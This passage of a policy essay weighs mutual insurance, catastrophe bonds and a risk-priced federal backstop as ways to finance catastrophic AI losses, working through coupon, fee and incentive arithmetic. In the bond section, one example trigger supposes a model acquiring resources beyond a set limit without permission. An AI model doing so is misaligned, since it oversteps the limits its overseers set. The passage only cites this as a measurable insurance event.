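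Nuclear power again provides the most encouraging example. Plant operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects plants and shares good practice among them. When one company ignored its warnings, INPO took them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

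The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. According to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, public support for nuclear energy had fallen from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979, so one plant's failure hurt every operator. The article acknowledges that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms and that nuclear plants are harder to hide than model weights.

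Sharing losses can also make a developer less careful. Suppose a developer causes a $50 billion loss that it could have paid itself. If five members of a mutual split the bill equally, the developer pays only $10 billion, so it has a fifth of the financial incentive to prevent the accident. The rule proposed in Lawfare avoids this because the developer pays everything it can before its rivals pay anything. A mutual would need large deductibles, risk-based premiums or strict inspections to achieve the same result.

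The members might also agree on lax standards. Their combined assets are $900 billion, so even together they are judgment-proof for a $10 trillion loss, and none has much reason to press the others to guard against one. They could also use strict standards to keep out new competitors, or share business plans in the name of safety. Trout replies that regulators can control a monopoly's premiums, and that INPO worked because its members feared both public opinion and the government. This suggests that a mutual can make a regulator more effective but is a poor replacement for one.

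Public disclosure would help here, because outsiders could compare the mutual's standards with its members' incidents. But INPO normally keeps its warnings within the industry, and its appeal to the regulator was an exception. An AI mutual run the same way might share very little of its extensive knowledge about its members with the public.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers that don't want to bear the whole cost of a hurricane can pay investors to take part of the risk. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers do the same. The developer sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to hedge funds and other large investors and keeps their money in safe assets. Each year the developer pays the investors a fee, called a coupon. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage. Otherwise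 they get it back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside from the start, it can be paid out even if the catastrophe bankrupts the developer.

The contract has to define what triggers a payment. Paying only after a court awards damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be quicker, but the event might not coincide with a real catastrophe. A third option is to pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. This avoids arguments about whose model caused the loss, but makes each developer less accountable for its own model. Reti and Weil suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable technical failure moves the money into escrow and a court decides whether to release it.

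Investors want more than their expected loss, especially for an unfamiliar risk. The coupon is

coupon = p × (1 + m)

where p is the expected loss as a share of the bond and m is the risk multiple. Reti and Weil guess that p would be 2 percent a year and m between 4 and 6, which gives a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

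Solving the equation for p gives a market estimate of the risk. If the bond pays out in full when triggered, p is the probability of the trigger, so a 12 percent coupon and a multiple of 5 imply a 2 percent chance a year. But nobody observes the multiple, m. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, and with a multiple of 2 the same coupon implies a 4 percent chance. The estimate would still be much better than anything available from share prices.

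A bond could also reward safety more strongly than ordinary insurance does. Suppose A and B each issue $500 million of bonds against a loss that has a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year at A and a 2 percent chance at B. With a multiple of 5 for both, A pays $6 million a year and B pays $60 million. If B became as safe as A, it would save $54 million a year, six times the reduction in expected payouts.

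All this assumes that investors can tell A from B. With hurricanes, the issuer and the investors can study the same weather records, but an AI developer knows far more about its models than anyone who buys its bonds. If investors couldn't tell the two apart and asked both for the average, $33 million a year, A would probably decline. The yield would then reflect investors' suspicion of any developer willing to sell, and would be a poor measure of the risk from frontier AI in general.

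Under Reti and Weil's proposal, developers would have to publish measures of their risk and accept outside audits before investors would buy their bonds. An independent index of each developer's safety would set part of the coupon. This proposal depends on public information more than any of the others, because the investors have no relationship with the developer and can't send inspectors. But building the index would require solving the verification and measurement problems that insurers already face. If investors all relied on the index, the bonds' yield would mostly reflect that one assessment and add little independent evidence of risk.

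They also argue that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the danger may be greater than developers or regulators assume. That is possible, but investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger, or because a catastrophe that wiped out the bonds would probably lower the value of their technology shares on the same day. Bond yields also can't reflect the chance of extinction, since investors would die whether or not they had bought the bonds.

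### A federal backstop

The government can pay for losses that would ruin any insurer. Some industry officials have already called for it to backstop AI liabilities, according to Hindustan Times. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop but not put it into effect until there is enough data on losses to design it properly. Fathom, which promotes private verifiers, sponsored CSIS's research, though it has a more obvious interest in the paper's proposal to license verifiers than in the backstop.

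The plan is layered like the Price-Anderson Act. Developers and their insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry fund would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would cover the rest. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes the same three layers. CSIS insists that public money come after industry money so that companies still have a financial incentive to prevent losses.

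It also proposes that the law state in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and which official decides. It cites the insurance dispute over the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack as a warning. Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to roughly $1.4 billion of losses, and settled only in January 2024.

The main objection is that a free guarantee subsidises risk. If the government paid for everything above $20 billion and B owed nothing beyond that, B's expected bill would fall from $100 million to $20 million a year. The precaution would then save B only $10 million instead of $50 million. Victims would be much better off after a disaster, but B would have less reason to prevent one. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the American terrorism programme has had this effect.

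Developers would take the government backstop into account whether or not it ever paid a claim. CSIS overlooks this effect when it says the backstop would pay nothing and cost nothing if AI turns out to be insurable. Trout offers a better defence, arguing that governments can't credibly promise not to rescue an important industry or its victims. If developers already expect a rescue, a formal programme at least lets the government charge for it.

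Trout would base an AI developer's fee on its risk. The early nuclear programme instead based each plant's fee on its maximum power output, so an operator could reduce the fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. In the example, a fair fee for the losses between $20 billion and $1 trillion would be $980 million a year. Halving the risk would save B $490 million of this and another $10 million on the first layer, for the full $500 million.

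The fee requires an estimate of the probability, and Trout would get it by surveying independent experts and the developers themselves. To encourage honest answers, he would use a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted:

score = log (actual share ÷ predicted share)

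Suppose the experts predict that 20 percent of them will call the risk high, and 30 percent do. Those who called it high score about 0.41, and those who called it low score about −0.13. Someone who sincerely thinks the risk is high will tend to expect others to agree, so honesty looks like the best way to score well. A developer has a reason to lie because it wants a low fee, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee. Competitors could still exaggerate a developer's risk to make it pay more, which is one reason he wants most respondents to be independent.

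With this method, a developer could reveal what its secret tests imply about the danger without publishing the tests. But the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, and honest experts can all be wrong about something that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Weil and Arnold doubt that anyone can feasibly measure AI risk in advance in order to tax it, and that doubt applies equally to this fee.

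Trout would spend the money on safety research that developers choose together. The government would add to private contributions so that a project's total funding equals the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. If four developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but it would add nothing if a single developer gave $4 million. This formula rewards research that several companies find useful, though companies could also collude to claim the subsidy.

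### Which doubts the proposals meet

*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume someone can pay for the harm afterwards. It concludes that only licensing, testing and the power to stop a project will work against catastrophic harm. The premise is correct for extinction, and none of these proposals can set a price afterwards. Weil's damages, Hanson's multiplier and Trout's fee partly avoid the objection because they collect money beforehand. But a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction, valued at $10 million a life, would mean a fee of $80 billion a year. B would run out of money in its second year, so the fee would amount to a ban for a risk of that kind.

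| Proposal | Developer can't pay | No record of losses | Average doesn't settle | One cause hits everyone | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-miss damages (Weil) | Met if near misses are frequent | Not met | Not met | Needs no insurer | Beforehand only |
| Foom liability (Hanson) | Met if near misses are frequent | Sidestepped with a chosen multiplier | Sidestepped in the same way | Needs no insurer | Beforehand only |
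| Compulsory insurance with a cap | Met up to the policy limit | Partly met, because insurers must study causes | Met for the insurer, not for victims | Not met | Not met |
| Shared liability or a mutual | Met up to the members' combined assets | Partly met, because members pool what they know | Met only with a cap | Not met, since members may share a flaw | Not met |
| Catastrophe bonds | Met up to the money held | Not met, since buyers know less than the developer | Met for investors, not for victims | Partly met with money from outside insurance | Not met |
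| Federal backstop without a fee | Victims get paid, but the developer takes less care | Not met | Met only with a cap | Mostly met | Not met |
| Federal backstop with a risk-based fee (Trout) | Met if the developer can afford the fee | Partly met through expert surveys | Not met | Mostly met | Beforehand only |
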